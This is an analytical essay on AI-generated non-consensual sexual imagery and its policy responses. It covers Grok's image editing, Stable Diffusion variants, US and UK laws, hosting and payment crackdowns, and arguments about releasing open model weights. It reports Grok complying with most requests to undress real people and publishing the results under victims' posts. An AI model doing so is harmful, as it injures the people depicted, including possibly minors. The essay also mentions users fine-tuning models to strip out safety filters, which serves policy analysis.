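Hosting also leaves evidence of misuse. The Center could estimate Grok's output because a single service had made all the images and posted them publicly, whereas nobody can draw a random sample of what people make with Wan at home. Ofcom could use its legal powers to demand information from a known company, and the states knew whom to sue.

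These controls protect no one until the owner decides to use them. Users had complained about Grok undressing women in photographs since at least June 2025, when one post on the subject drew more than 27 million views. xAI could have blocked those requests at any time in the following six months. Keeping the weights on xAI's servers did not help the people in the pictures. They may have been worse off than if someone had used Stable Diffusion privately, because Grok automatically published the results under the victims' own posts.

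Harm from a hosted service can be larger and faster because so many people already use it, but the company running the service can end most of it with one decision. Harm from a downloadable model grows more slowly and depends on volunteers who build tools, but no single company can stop it that way. Grok's image editing became much stricter within three weeks, while people were still making sexual images with versions of Stable Diffusion that were more than three years old.

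### Does competition push owners to loosen their filters?

Virginia alleges in its lawsuit that Musk and his colleagues removed standard safeguards to push a "lagging product" to tens of millions of new users, according to The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot’s generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026). No court has yet tested these allegations, and the company blames users who broke its rules.

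Better evidence comes from Siddiqui and colleagues, who interviewed more than half a dozen former employees of X and xAI and obtained internal documents. In their account, Musk returned to xAI in spring 2025 determined to make Grok more popular. Grok then ranked dozens of places below ChatGPT among free iPhone apps. He promoted a new measure, "user active seconds", which tracked how long people spent talking to the chatbot.

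xAI loosened its rules on sexual content in the same months. It had originally told several teams reviewing Grok's output to skip sexual material, so that the model would not learn to produce it. By summer 2025, managers were telling at least one reviewer that labelling AI nudes was fine. The reviewer often saw requests to undress someone and estimated that Grok complied about 90% of the time. Safety staff at X repeatedly warned managers that the tools could produce illegal images of children or celebrities. xAI's own safety team had two or three people for most of the year, compared with dozens in similar teams at OpenAI and other rivals.

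Downloads of the Grok app were 72% higher in the first 19 days of January than in the same period of December, and Musk boasted about its rise in the app rankings. People may not have come for the sexual images, since news coverage of the scandal also publicized the app and Musk was promoting a new model at the time. But the company gained users during the worst weeks of the abuse, so the abuse did not hurt it commercially, at least at first.

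Many of the sources are anonymous former staff who may have had grievances, but their account is specific and fits the public sequence of events. It supports the claim that xAI loosened its rules to compete. It is weaker evidence that competition generally leads companies to loosen their rules, because xAI's rivals were also under commercial pressure and mostly kept strict limits on sexual images of real people. For example, OpenAI released Sora with restrictions on depicting people while several competitors were catching up.

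How permissive a company makes its generator may depend more on its market position than on the amount of competition. xAI was behind, and permissiveness was one of the few things it could offer that the leaders did not. In 2022, the least restricted generator also came from a newcomer, Stability AI, which lost users when it tried a stricter model. But these are only two cases, and Midjourney, another newcomer, banned adult content and prospered.

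David Evan Harris of the University of California, Berkeley, who used to work on responsible AI at Meta, told the Washington Post that most companies had at first avoided realistic images of real people but were now loosening those limits as they tried to show user growth. OpenAI's decision in September 2022 to allow uploads of real faces again is an early example, though OpenAI attributed it to better safeguards. Public anger can also lead companies to strengthen safeguards. After the scandal, xAI advertised several safety jobs, including one building models that detect abusive content.

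## 2023 to 2026: what laws, hosting sites and payment companies changed

Public anger pushed xAI to restrict Grok within weeks, which was possible because xAI still controlled the model. No company controls the copies of Stable Diffusion on home computers, so lawmakers and businesses had to find other places to intervene. A fake made with an open-weight model can involve five parties: the developer that publishes the model, a hosting site that distributes it and its variants, an app that sells access to people who can't run it themselves, the user who makes the picture, and a social platform that spreads it. Kamachee and colleagues see developers and hosting sites as the bottlenecks, since there are few of them. So far, most American enforcement has instead targeted people who publish fakes and websites that carry them.

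| Measure | Where it acts | Status |
|---|---|---|
| US ban on publishing intimate fakes | Users | In force since May 2025 |
| US duty to remove intimate images within 48 hours | Social platforms and other websites | In force since May 2026 |
| British offences of creating or requesting an intimate fake | Users | On the statute book before 2026's new Act |
| British ban on nudification tools | Apps and their makers | Passed April 2026; police guidance in October |
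| British ban on tools made for CSAM | Makers, owners and suppliers of model variants | Passed April 2026; no start date as of August |
| Arkansas Act 827 | Developers and providers | Enacted April 2025 |
| Minnesota ban on nudification technology | Apps and general image tools | Under challenge from xAI since July 2026 |
| Civitai's ban on models of real people | Hosting site | Since May 2025 |

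### Publishing a fake becomes a federal crime

The main American law, the *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), made it a federal crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person without consent, whether the image is a photograph or a fake. Agreeing to the making of an image does not count as agreeing to its publication. For a fake of an adult, prosecutors must also show that publication caused harm or that the publisher meant it to. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the image shows a minor. Threatening to publish a fake is also a crime, which covers some of the extortion that child-protection groups have reported.

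The Act does not punish someone who makes a fake of an adult and keeps it private. It also covers only fakes that a reasonable person could not tell from a real picture. This may exclude crude fakes, which can also harm victims.

The first conviction under the Take It Down Act came in April 2026, when an Ohio man pleaded guilty. NCOSE, a group that campaigns against sexual exploitation, reports in *Progress! Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act Gathers Momentum* (2026) that he had more than 100 AI models available on his phone and had harassed his victims with calls, texts and online posts. A court later sentenced him to 15 years. 404 Media's *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* reports that he had also posted more than 700 images to a website dedicated to child sexual abuse. The Act's maximum is three years per offence, so the sentence probably reflects mainly his other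 crimes.

Federal prosecutors in New York charged two men with posting thousands of fake images and videos. The targets included celebrities, elected officials and people the men knew, according to *Two Individuals Arrested for Publishing AI Deepfake Pornography* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of New York). The government also seized the web addresses of two sites that published fakes, the first such seizures under the Act. Seizing an address makes a site harder to find, but operators who still have the files can move to a new address.

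These cases involve people who published on a large scale or contacted their victims directly, which makes them the easiest to catch. No one has yet measured whether the prosecutions have deterred anyone else. The 4chan board that Cui and colleagues studied was still busy in early 2026, when publishing many of its images was already a federal crime.

### The 48-hour removal rule

The Act gave websites a year to set up a way for victims to request the removal of an image. A victim must sign the request, identify the image, state in good faith that it is non-consensual and give contact details. The site then has 48 hours to remove the image and must make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. An abuser can use an image generator to make a new fake of the same person in seconds, and because it is not an identical copy, the victim has to find and report it separately.

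The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, began enforcing this duty on 19 May 2026. It had reminded 15 large companies of their obligations the week before, and when enforcement began it sent warning letters to 12 nudification services, according to FTC (2026). Companies that break the law risk a penalty of up to $53,088 per violation.

In its letters to the nudification services, the FTC treated them as platforms under the Act and objected that they had no removal process. This approach is roundabout, because a business that exists to make such images could meet this particular demand by adding a complaints form and go on selling fakes. By early December, there was no public sign that the agency had sued any of the 12.

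Most large platforms had a reporting route by the deadline. Indicator's *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes* checked 16 apps and websites three times in the week before and found one on all but Apple's App Store. Some routes were hard to find or required an account. Bluesky users, for example, had to log in and look under "Adult content". Google lets people ask it to remove explicit fakes from its search results, but ads for paid removal services can push the platforms' free forms down the results page.

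A reporting form helps only if the company acts on the reports. When researchers tested X's reporting system in 2024, X failed to remove the fake nudes they flagged. *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online* (Hindi, 2026) describes research which found that X removed AI-generated nudes far more quickly when reports cited copyright law than when they cited X's own nudity policy. Unlike that policy, copyright law already carried legal consequences for slow platforms. This is the best available evidence that a legal duty could speed up removal, but the test predates the new rule and so does not measure its effect. Copyright is also a poor substitute for most victims, who may not own the rights to the altered photograph.

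Measuring the effect would require figures on how many requests platforms receive, how fast they respond and how often they refuse. Techdirt's *Hey Platforms* asked companies to publish these in their regular transparency reports. It also pointed out that the Act has no penalty for bad-faith requests and gives people no right to appeal when a platform removes their picture.

Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford, who had corrected the misreading of the American CSAM figures, expects platforms to delete too much. They can be fined for leaving an illegal image up but are immune if they remove a lawful one in good faith, so she predicts they will "shoot first, ask questions never". She worries about false complaints against trans people, sex workers who consented to their pictures, and political critics. She also expects lenient enforcement against companies close to the Trump administration, especially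 X. The FTC did include X in its May letters, but those letters carried no penalty.

The rule works poorly in private channels, where victims cannot see the material and so cannot report it. Kamachee and colleagues cite a count of 52 Telegram groups used to access nudification services, with at least a million users in total.

### Britain criminalises making fakes and the tools for making them

In Britain, a person can break the law without publishing a fake intimate image. In *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* (2026), two government ministers described existing offences of creating such an image of an adult and of asking someone else to create one. The offence of asking is aimed at request boards like the one on 4chan. Police still have to find out who made or requested an image, which is difficult when the maker worked at home and the requester was anonymous.

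The UK's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* added offences covering tools, including one that carries up to five years in prison for making, adapting, possessing or supplying something designed to create CSAM. The definition includes programs, electronic information and services, so it should cover a small add-on file as well as a website. The offence also applies to British companies and citizens acting abroad, and managers who consent to it are personally liable.

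The tool must have been "made or adapted" for creating such images. This appears to exclude a general model such as Stable Diffusion, even if offenders often use it, but to include a variant fine-tuned on abuse images. The distinction protects ordinary users and developers, but it also means the offence gives developers of general models no new reason to filter their training data.

A hosting site does not commit the offence if it was unaware of what a user had uploaded and removed the file promptly once it found out. This gives sites a strong reason to act on reports, but much less reason to search their own collections. The offence did not take effect when Parliament passed the Act in April, and the official text still showed no start date in August.

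The same Act banned nudification tools. In October, the Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) gave police guidance on the new offences, which suggests that enforcement had begun or was close. The Act also created a 48-hour removal duty like the American one, with personal criminal liability for failing to comply, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's summary, *Online Safety* (2026). It is too early for evidence of any effect. Many nudification services operate from outside Britain, so British police will have more trouble reaching them than a British reseller.

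In November, Ofcom proposed tougher rules for online platforms on child sexual abuse material, including AI-generated material, with fines of up to 10% of worldwide revenue (IBTimes UK, *UK Strikes Back Against AI Child Abuse With Tough New Rules*, 2026). The government said platforms would have to remove users as soon as they shared abuse material (DCMS, *Crackdown on child sexual abuse material*, 2026). The IWF (2026) has urged the EU to act as well, after finding more AI-generated abuse images in the first half of the year than in all of 2025.

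Police forces have also cooperated across borders under older laws against child sexual abuse material. In early 2025 they arrested dozens of people in connection with an international online community, with hundreds of members, devoted to AI-generated abuse images.

### Can a law reach the developer?

Arkansas has gone furthest towards holding developers responsible. Its Act 827 lets the state attorney general sue the developer or provider of an image generator used to make an illegal fake, if the company lacked "reasonable safeguards". Kamachee and colleagues quote the Act as an example of a law that applies to models as well as images.

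Its force depends on what a court considers reasonable for a model that anyone can download and alter. A court might decide that including a safety filter, as Stable Diffusion did, was enough, or that the filter was ineffective because users could remove it. In the second case, the developer would have to point to something harder to remove, such as filtered training data. Fine-tuning can undo even that, so a strict reading might leave no lawful way to publish the weights of a capable image generator.

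The attorney general would also need to know what the developer had done. Kamachee and colleagues argue that developers will keep disclosing little unless they face outside pressure, because a company that volunteers details exposes itself to criticism that less open competitors avoid. They favour disclosure rules, but warn that some other requirements, such as staged release, could be harder for academics and small developers to meet than for large companies.

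Developers cannot lawfully test their safeguards against child sexual abuse material (CSAM) directly, so Kale and colleagues want governments to let vetted institutions run the tests under secure conditions.

Minnesota banned nudification technology outright, and xAI sued in July 2026 to block the law as unconstitutional. Masnick (2026), in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, condemned both Grok's conduct and nudification apps, but thought xAI was right because the state had drafted its ban too broadly. A tool that can undress a stranger can also alter a picture of a consenting adult, which American courts may protect as free expression. Britain's ban on tools made for CSAM avoids most of this problem because those tools have almost no lawful use.

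### Payment companies and Civitai

Civitai made its most important change in May 2025, when it banned models designed to reproduce real people, under pressure from payment companies and new regulations. Its card processor stopped handling its card payments the same month. The site let users make model variants as well as share them, and by its own count people trained 446,000 add-on files there in 2024. 404 Media called the ban a major blow to the trade in non-consensual AI pornography.

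Payment companies could achieve this because Civitai needed to charge its customers. A card processor does not have to prove a crime or identify a victim, and can act in days. But it can also cut off lawful adult material, with no court to hear the site's objection.

Users responded by organising an archive, saving more than 5,000 of the banned models and uploading them to Hugging Face. Some depicted celebrities and were made using pictures taken when they were minors. Hugging Face's rules prohibited such models, but it left some up for nearly five months despite repeated requests to remove them, and others stayed online after removals had begun. A host that took as long to remove a model built for CSAM would find it hard to argue under the new British law that it had acted promptly.

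Even so, the ban probably made many models harder to find. Hawkins and colleagues had counted 34,439 "Celebrity" variants on Civitai at the end of 2024, so the 5,000 re-uploads equal about 15% of them. This is only a rough guide to what survived in public, because Civitai had more variants by May 2025 and a separate site was also archiving its models. Anyone who had already downloaded a file could keep using it, but newcomers lost the largest catalogue and the search function and download rankings that had helped them find the best files.

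The count by Hawkins and colleagues has no good equivalent from after the ban. In May 2026, Kamachee and colleagues searched Civitai and Hugging Face for seven words often associated with abusive models and found over 29,000 results, mostly on Civitai. But the words were broad, so a matching model may not depict a real person or be meant for abuse. Civitai's ban did not cover sexual variants in general, and the search shows that the site remained a major source of them.

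In 2023, NCOSE complained that GitHub, the main site for sharing software, carried programs for making sexual fakes, one of which linked directly to a leading deepfake pornography site. Distribution of such programs later shifted towards Civitai and Hugging Face.

App stores and social networks could have a larger effect on nudification services, which need a steady supply of new customers. Indicator's *AI nudifiers pivot to video* found ten services using mainstream platforms, run by companies such as Apple, Google and Meta, to reach customers in the two weeks after the TAKE IT DOWN Act passed in 2025. Some had begun turning a single photograph into a short explicit video. The platforms' duties under the Act had not yet started, so these findings are not evidence that the law failed.

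The traffic figures are also inconclusive. Graphika's September 2023 count covered 34 services, while Indicator's October 2025 count covered only one, and both came before the FTC sent its warnings in May 2026.

### Does anything help once a model is out?

Many people have concluded from cases like these that safeguards are pointless after an open-weight release. Copies persist, and when one site bans a variant, someone uploads it to another. When Runway withdrew Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face in 2024, the copies people had already downloaded were unaffected. A developer's safeguards may also achieve little if users can choose a model with fewer restrictions, as they did when they stayed with version 1 of Stable Diffusion instead of moving to the filtered version 2.

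Kamachee and colleagues reject this argument, which they call "cat-out-of-the-bag". They say obstacles still deter unskilled users, many of them teenagers, a point they also make in defence of filtering training data. They add that keeping the tools out of mainstream app stores and websites prevents the practice from seeming normal.

Their evidence again comes from online piracy. They cite the 11–14% rise in legal sales after search links were removed, and a 2017 study that found people turned to legal sources when search engines ranked piracy sites lower.

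The comparison supports the general point that small obstacles change what casual users do, but the percentage cannot be carried over because it measures legal sales, not piracy. Suppose a film sells 100,000 copies and people pirate it 400,000 times. If sales rise 12%, and each of the 12,000 additional buyers would otherwise have pirated the film once, piracy falls by only 3%. The fall would be larger if other people gave up without buying anything, but the sales figures do not show how many did.

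Someone who cannot find a pirated film can buy it legally, but a sexual image of a classmate made without their consent has no legal version. Some people who cannot get such an image would settle for ordinary pornography or forget the idea. Others, probably including those who want to humiliate a particular person, would search harder because nothing else would satisfy them.

The surge in sexualised pictures made with Grok's one-click editing feature on X is a strong sign that convenience affects how many people make them. People had been able to make such pictures at home for more than three years, but most of those who used the feature evidently had not done so, or had done so on a much smaller scale.

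Obstacles should therefore work best against nudification services. Their customers often could not run a model themselves, and the services rely on advertising, search results, app stores and card payments, which other companies can withdraw. The same measures do little to stop someone who already has a model and the skill to use it. They are also weaker against organised child abusers, who, as Kale and colleagues note, work together to get around safeguards.

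Skilled makers can undo some of the benefit of closing nudification apps by making images for people who lack their skills, as they did on the 4chan board. A teenager who can no longer find an app could still post a photograph there and wait for someone to alter it. That takes longer, often fails and is itself a crime in Britain, so it would deter some people. But closing the apps without also pursuing the most active makers would leave others a way to get the same picture.

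## The arguments about what 2022 predicts for more dangerous capabilities

Stable Diffusion, which anyone could download, came out less than five months after OpenAI's restricted preview of DALL-E 2, a comparable model. Within months of Stable Diffusion's release, Casper, Christoffersen and Yew described the episode as a warning about AI systems far more dangerous than image generators. They asked what would happen if a company previewed something more powerful and a competitor copied it just as quickly.

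They held the originator and the imitator jointly responsible. OpenAI's safeguards had kept misuse of its own service fairly low, but they believed safeguards fail if another company soon offers the same ability without them. They thought OpenAI should have expected this, since other groups had already built their own versions of its language model GPT-3.

According to Casper and colleagues, OpenAI and the AI laboratory DeepMind had a strategy of building very powerful AI first so that a responsible company would control it. Imitation also threatened this strategy. If competitors can catch up within months, the strategy makes the technology arrive sooner without keeping it under a responsible company's control.

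They proposed that developers limit each model to a narrow purpose that users cannot change, restrict access to it, and publish a full account of its drawbacks and benefits. An open-weight developer would struggle to keep a model's purpose narrow, because users have repeatedly fine-tuned models to restore missing abilities. Restricting access protects the public only while every developer of a comparable model does the same.

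On the online forum where the essay appeared, one reader objected that a critic in the 1910s could have rejected film because of its use in propaganda. Another noted that people use cameras for sex crimes, yet nobody restricts cameras for that reason. The first reader also argued that if OpenAI had declined to build such a model, someone else would have. Casper and colleagues replied that it would not have happened so soon.

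Their position depends on two claims that can both be true: that imitation was easy enough to defeat OpenAI's safeguards, and that without OpenAI's example it would have been slow enough for restraint to have gained a useful amount of time.

### The argument in steps

In general form, the argument runs as follows:

1. When a company demonstrates a capability, others learn that it is possible and that people want it.
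2. Other groups can find or afford what they need to build it.
3. At least one of those groups prefers to publish its weights.
4. Nobody can take back published weights.
5. Therefore, a developer that restricts its own model only delays the day when anyone can use the capability.

The demonstration probably mattered less in 2022 than Casper and colleagues believed, because the method and data behind Stable Diffusion were already public. That also weakens their case for focusing regulation on originators, which is based on the idea that originating is harder than copying and that few companies can originate.

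The ingredients were clearly available, and the computing cost about $600,000. This step depends most on the particular technology, because another capability might need secret methods or a far larger budget.

Stability AI preferred openness, but it was the only developer to publish a strong image generator in the summer of 2022. One case is not enough to conclude that some developer will always prefer openness, although by 2026 several companies were regularly publishing the weights of very capable models.

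The claim that nobody can reverse a release also held. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) emphasises that a developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but can never take them back.

OpenAI's restraint therefore caused a delay of at most 138 days. Restraint may still be worthwhile in other cases, because the length of the delay depends on how many other groups can build the same thing and how many of them also hold back.

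### How the number of developers matters

Suppose that each of *n* groups can build a capability, and that each independently publishes it with probability *p*. Then:

chance of at least one release = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If *p* is 10%, the chance is 27% with three groups and 65% with ten. If one group promises never to publish, the chance falls from 27% to 19% when there are three groups, but only from 65% to 61% when there are ten.

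In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg used this formula to explain how well-meaning groups can collectively make a bad decision. In their model, each group wants to act only if the action would benefit everyone, and each estimates the benefit with some random error. The action goes ahead if even one group thinks it worthwhile, so the outcome depends on the most optimistic estimate.

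In one example, several groups, none of them selfish or careless, each decide whether to take a harmful action with a true value of −1. Their errors in estimating that value follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A single group would mistake the action for a good one about 16% of the time. With four groups, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 50%.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that a group in this position should ask what it would conclude if it knew that all the others were more pessimistic. In a version of the model with four groups, the best rule is for each to act only if it estimates the benefit at 1 or more, rather than at anything above zero. Groups can also share their evidence, vote, or defer to an institution. In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they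 could discuss its safety. They settled on guidelines at a conference in February 1975.

The independence assumption fits 2022 badly. Developers read the same research and face similar public pressure, so they tend to make similar choices. Suppose each of ten groups has a 2% chance of publishing in cautious times and an 18% chance in bolder times, and the two are equally likely. The average is still 10%, but the chance that at least one group publishes falls to 52%, from 65% with independent choices. If all ten always made the same choice, that chance would be 10%.

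Groups also differ in their principles and business plans. If nine groups would never publish and a tenth certainly will, the average probability is again 10%, but a release is certain. This is closer to what happened in 2022. Emad Mostaque, Stability AI's chief executive, had based his strategy on openness, so his decision to publish followed from that strategy rather than from a random error in a calculation that every group shared.

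A developer that expects a rival to publish has less reason to hold back, so adding more developers can raise each one's probability of publishing as well as the probability that at least one does. Mostaque thought that the technology would spread whatever his company did. Sam Altman wanted OpenAI to publish a small language model before Stability AI could.

If the leading developers had voted in the summer of 2022, they might have decided against publishing the weights. But companies that kept their weights private were also protecting their revenue, so the result would have been an unreliable guide to the public good. The women who later appeared in fakes would have had no say. Bostrom and colleagues discuss this problem and leave open whether everyone affected should have a vote.

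The formula gives the chance of a release but doesn't show whether the release would be a mistake. If publishing is good on balance, the public benefits when one group is willing to ignore the others. Bostrom and colleagues concede that many valuable advances came from people who defied their contemporaries, and that the principle they propose might have done more harm than good in the past. The forum post *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* uses this concession to argue against them.

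*Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) takes a position between the two. Armstrong argues that society usually limits the harm from individual misjudgements. For example, a chemist can send a promising but possibly toxic molecule on for further testing because later drug trials exist to catch the danger. He thinks extra caution matters most for new technologies, poorly regulated areas, and small chances of enormous harm. Image generators met the first two conditions in 2022. A model that made biological weapons much easier to build could meet all three.

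### Why image generators may be a special case

Stable Diffusion spread under unusually favourable conditions. It was cheap to train and ran on home computers, captioned images were abundant, and millions of people wanted pictures. Someone who misused it needed only photographs of the victim, and few laws prohibited this. A capability that lacked several of these advantages might stay restricted for longer, or do less harm once public.

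Cost is one clear difference. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, estimated that training Meta's Llama 2 family of language models would cost around $6 million in computing, ten times the figure for Stable Diffusion. The leading models since then have cost far more. Stanford HAI's *Governing Open Foundation Models* (2023) pointed out that requiring licences for models that take a lot of computing to train would do nothing about sexual fakes, because image generators need vastly less. Such a rule could cover the large general models that are most useful to a cyberattacker.

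Running the largest models is also harder. Commey (2026) reports in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that Moonshot, a Chinese company, recommends at least 64 specialised processors for its Kimi K3 model, whose weights it published in July 2026. Tse and colleagues conclude that the misuse risk from the largest open models is concentrated among well-resourced groups. The hardware barrier is lower for smaller models. The larger of OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, published in 2025, runs on a single data-centre processor, which people can rent by the hour.

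The table compares the conditions of 2022 with those for the two capabilities that worry researchers most.

| Condition | Sexual fakes, 2022 | Cyberattack | Biological design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of training | About $600,000 | Millions of dollars or more for a large general model | The same for a general model; specialised biology tools vary |
| Computer needed | Gaming PC | From one data-centre processor to 64 or more | The same for a general model; often less for a specialised tool |
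| Training data | Billions of free captioned images | Plentiful public code and reports of software flaws | Public papers and genetic sequences; less data on what makes a germ dangerous |
| Demand | Millions of people wanted pictures | Strong demand for coding and security tools | Strong demand for research tools; very few people want a weapon |
| What else a misuser needs | Photographs of the victim | A way into the target and a way to avoid detection | Materials, equipment and laboratory skill |
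| Law and defences | Few laws on fakes; victims could not block them | Hacking laws, layered security and software updates | Weapons bans, controls on materials and some screening of DNA orders |

Cyberattacks resemble image generation more closely than biological design does. An attacker can do everything from a computer. Nobody has to finance a model specifically for attacks, because customers already pay for models that write and repair code, and the same skill helps find flaws to exploit. Commey lists other steps that a successful attack requires, including choosing a target, gaining and keeping access, and staying hidden. A benchmark that measures only whether a model can find flaws therefore covers just the start of the process.

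Physical work is a much larger obstacle in biology than in image generation. A model can suggest a design in seconds, but someone still has to obtain materials, make the organism and keep it alive. This is the best reason to expect a biology model's release to have less effect than Stable Diffusion's did.

Specialised biology tools are an exception to the reassuring points about cost and hardware. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 23% of the highest-performing tools have high potential for misuse, and 61.5% of those are fully open. Only 3% of 375 tools surveyed have any safeguards. Many developers in this field have released their tools without first holding a restricted preview like DALL-E 2's in 2022. Users must still do the laboratory work themselves.

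The amount of harm per misuser also differs. Sexual fakes became a mass problem because many ordinary people made them, so measures that discourage casual users can prevent a lot of harm. With biological weapons, even one capable group could cause a catastrophe. The obstacles in the table reduce the number of people who could cause one, but society can tolerate far fewer failures.

### Measuring the harm a release adds

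Kapoor and colleagues argue that the debate should focus on marginal risk, meaning the risk an open model adds beyond what people can already do with web searches, older software and hosted models. Society already faces cyberattacks and sexual fakes, so their existence does not show that an open model makes them worse.

Kapoor and colleagues set out six steps for studying whether an open model adds risk. Researchers should describe who would misuse the model and how, estimate the existing risk, examine existing defences, look for evidence of added harm, consider how defences could improve, and state their assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues checked one earlier study for each of seven kinds of misuse and found six of the seven incomplete. On their own, these six could not establish that open models added risk, though Kapoor and colleagues stressed that this did not make them wrong.

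Kapoor and colleagues judged that open models added considerable risk of non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII). Older tools had already produced many fakes, including more than 100,000 sexualised images of women made with one Telegram bot. But fine-tuned open models had made it much easier to target a particular person, and there were documented victims. Kapoor and colleagues thought it infeasible to stop these models from spreading, because some ran on a phone. They recommended acting against the variants made for abuse and the sites that distribute the images.

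Kapoor and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about automated tools for finding software flaws. Attackers had used such tools for years, but in early 2024 the researchers knew of no evidence that anyone had successfully used an open model this way in an attack. Defenders could also run the same tools on their own software and fix the flaws first. This conclusion assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that the balance between attack and defense would not shift dramatically as models improved. AI has since become much better at finding flaws, so applying the low risk rating to current models would require new evidence.

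Gopal and colleagues studied whether open language models could help untrained people obtain a pandemic virus. Kapoor and colleagues objected that the study did not compare the model's help with information already on the internet. Two other studies from around the same time found that language models did not significantly increase access to the information needed for a biological attack. Kapoor and colleagues added that information might not be the main barrier.

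The paper therefore treated NCII differently, because researchers could trace every step from a downloaded model to an injured person. For biological attacks, researchers had not compared the models with existing tools, and many of the steps took place outside the computer. This judgement reflects the evidence in 2024 and does not establish that the risk was low. Some of the paper's 25 authors worked at organisations that publish or host open models, including Meta, Hugging Face and EleutherAI. The finding on NCII is more persuasive because it went against those employers' interests.

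### What openness is worth

A marginal-risk study covers only the harm that a release adds. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework does not weigh this harm against the benefits of the release or the downsides of withholding it.

Research is among the best-documented benefits of releasing a model's weights. Scientists can examine the model's internal workings, test whether fine-tuning defeats its safeguards, and repeat an experiment years later. Companies often retire hosted models, which makes earlier results impossible to check. A hosted model's filters can also block legitimate work, such as simulating online behaviour that includes abuse. Researchers have used open models to develop attacks that also worked on closed ones, which gave the closed models' owners a chance to fix the weakness.

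Open weights also let a hospital or bank run a model on its own computers without sending confidential records to another company. Developers can adapt a model to a language that large companies neglect. Tse and colleagues add that people can use such models where internet connections are unreliable, and that security teams can examine an attack without depending on a hosted service that may refuse their requests.

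Competition is a less certain benefit. A company that can download a capable model does not have to pay to train one, so more companies can sell products built on it. If they adapt their models in different ways, a single flaw is also less likely to affect everyone. But open weights do little to reduce dependence on the few companies that supply the processors, and Kapoor and colleagues found little research measuring the economic gains. Publishing weights without the training data also limits research, since scientists cannot trace the source of a model's biases.

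Casper's view appears to have changed. In 2022, he and his co-authors saw little basic social benefit in general image generators beyond entertainment. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), which he co-wrote, recognises clear benefits from open weights and favours a mix of open and closed development. It also says that it remains unclear how much more risk open models pose than closed ones.

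### When the evidence comes too late

Waiting for evidence of marginal harm is risky because the evidence may arrive only after a release that nobody can reverse. Someone who had applied the six steps on 22 August 2022, the day of Stable Diffusion's release, would have found Photoshop, face-swapping software and several undressing apps already in use. DreamBooth, which let users target private people, appeared only the following month, so even a careful study would probably have underestimated the harm. OpenAI's earlier comparison of its small GLIDE model with public tools similarly left out fine-tuning.

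Kapoor and colleagues ask researchers to consider how technology and defences might change, but acknowledge that the framework cannot account for dangers nobody has thought of. Solaiman argued in 2023 that waiting for long-term evidence is infeasible for powerful, high-risk systems. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) adds that comparisons with existing tools need a shared baseline, which is often hard to establish. Zhang also quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's parliament that current tests can reveal danger in an AI system but "cannot show that it is safe".

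A moving baseline creates another difficulty. If each of ten releases makes an attack 5% easier than it was with the previous tools, every release looks minor, but together they make the attack 63% easier. Researchers can avoid this by also comparing each new model with a fixed baseline, such as the tools of 2022, which the framework permits.

The sensible response is to require more evidence of safety as the possible harm grows, rather than to forbid every release that might turn out badly. No developer can prove that a general model is harmless, and demanding such proof would sacrifice the benefits of openness even where the danger was small. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers set stricter capability limits for open models than for hosted ones, because most safeguards disappear once the weights are public. Their recommendation has some credibility because Z.AI, one of the two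 organisations behind it, publishes open models itself.

A hosted preview lets a developer learn from real users while it can still change its mind about releasing the weights. But a preview would not have revealed what people could do with DreamBooth, since users of a hosted model cannot freely fine-tune it. A developer planning to publish weights would have to try harmful fine-tuning itself first.

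### Who would use the extra time

A delay has value only if it slows the people who would do harm or gives others time to prepare. Commey points out that these effects vary from group to group. A government hacking unit may be able to steal a restricted model, build its own or use a foreign equivalent, while a small hospital's security staff usually can't do any of these. If attackers find substitutes faster than defenders do, withholding a model can leave the defenders further behind.

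Withholding image models would have slowed the people who made sexual fakes. Most of those who later used nudification services could never have trained a model themselves, so they depended on someone else to publish one. Unskilled would-be hackers also depend on published models, but well-funded hackers depend on them much less.

One way to use a delay is to give defenders the model first and publish it later. Commey models this as a race in which the defenders must put protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the public release:

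chance that defenders finish first = μ ÷ (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Here μ is the rate at which defenders deploy protection, λ is the rate at which attackers obtain an equivalent model, and τ is the length of the head start in years. If defenders need five months on average and attackers need a little over a year, a one-year head start succeeds about 70% of the time. If defenders need two years and attackers need three months, it succeeds 11% of the time, and extending it indefinitely barely helps. These rates are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones.

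Defenders may have little time before open models catch up with closed ones. Commey reports that in July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute found leading open models about as good at cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier, a lag similar to the one between DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion. Software companies can fix many flaws in that time if they know about them, though their customers also have to install the updates.

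Some defenses against a biological attack take much longer to prepare. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists screening of DNA orders, early detection of outbreaks, and stockpiles of vaccines and medical equipment. A company that makes DNA could add screening fairly quickly, but governments would need far more than a few months to build stockpiles. The report also found little evidence on how well such measures work against risks from AI.

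In 2022, almost nobody was able to use the extra time that OpenAI's restraint provided. The American ban on publishing intimate fakes came almost three years after Stable Diffusion's release, so another five months would have made little difference to the law. A longer delay could still have helped with narrower tasks. Researchers might have found the links to child abuse images in LAION-5B before anyone trained a popular model on the dataset, and hosting sites could have banned model variants made to depict real people before tens of thousands existed.

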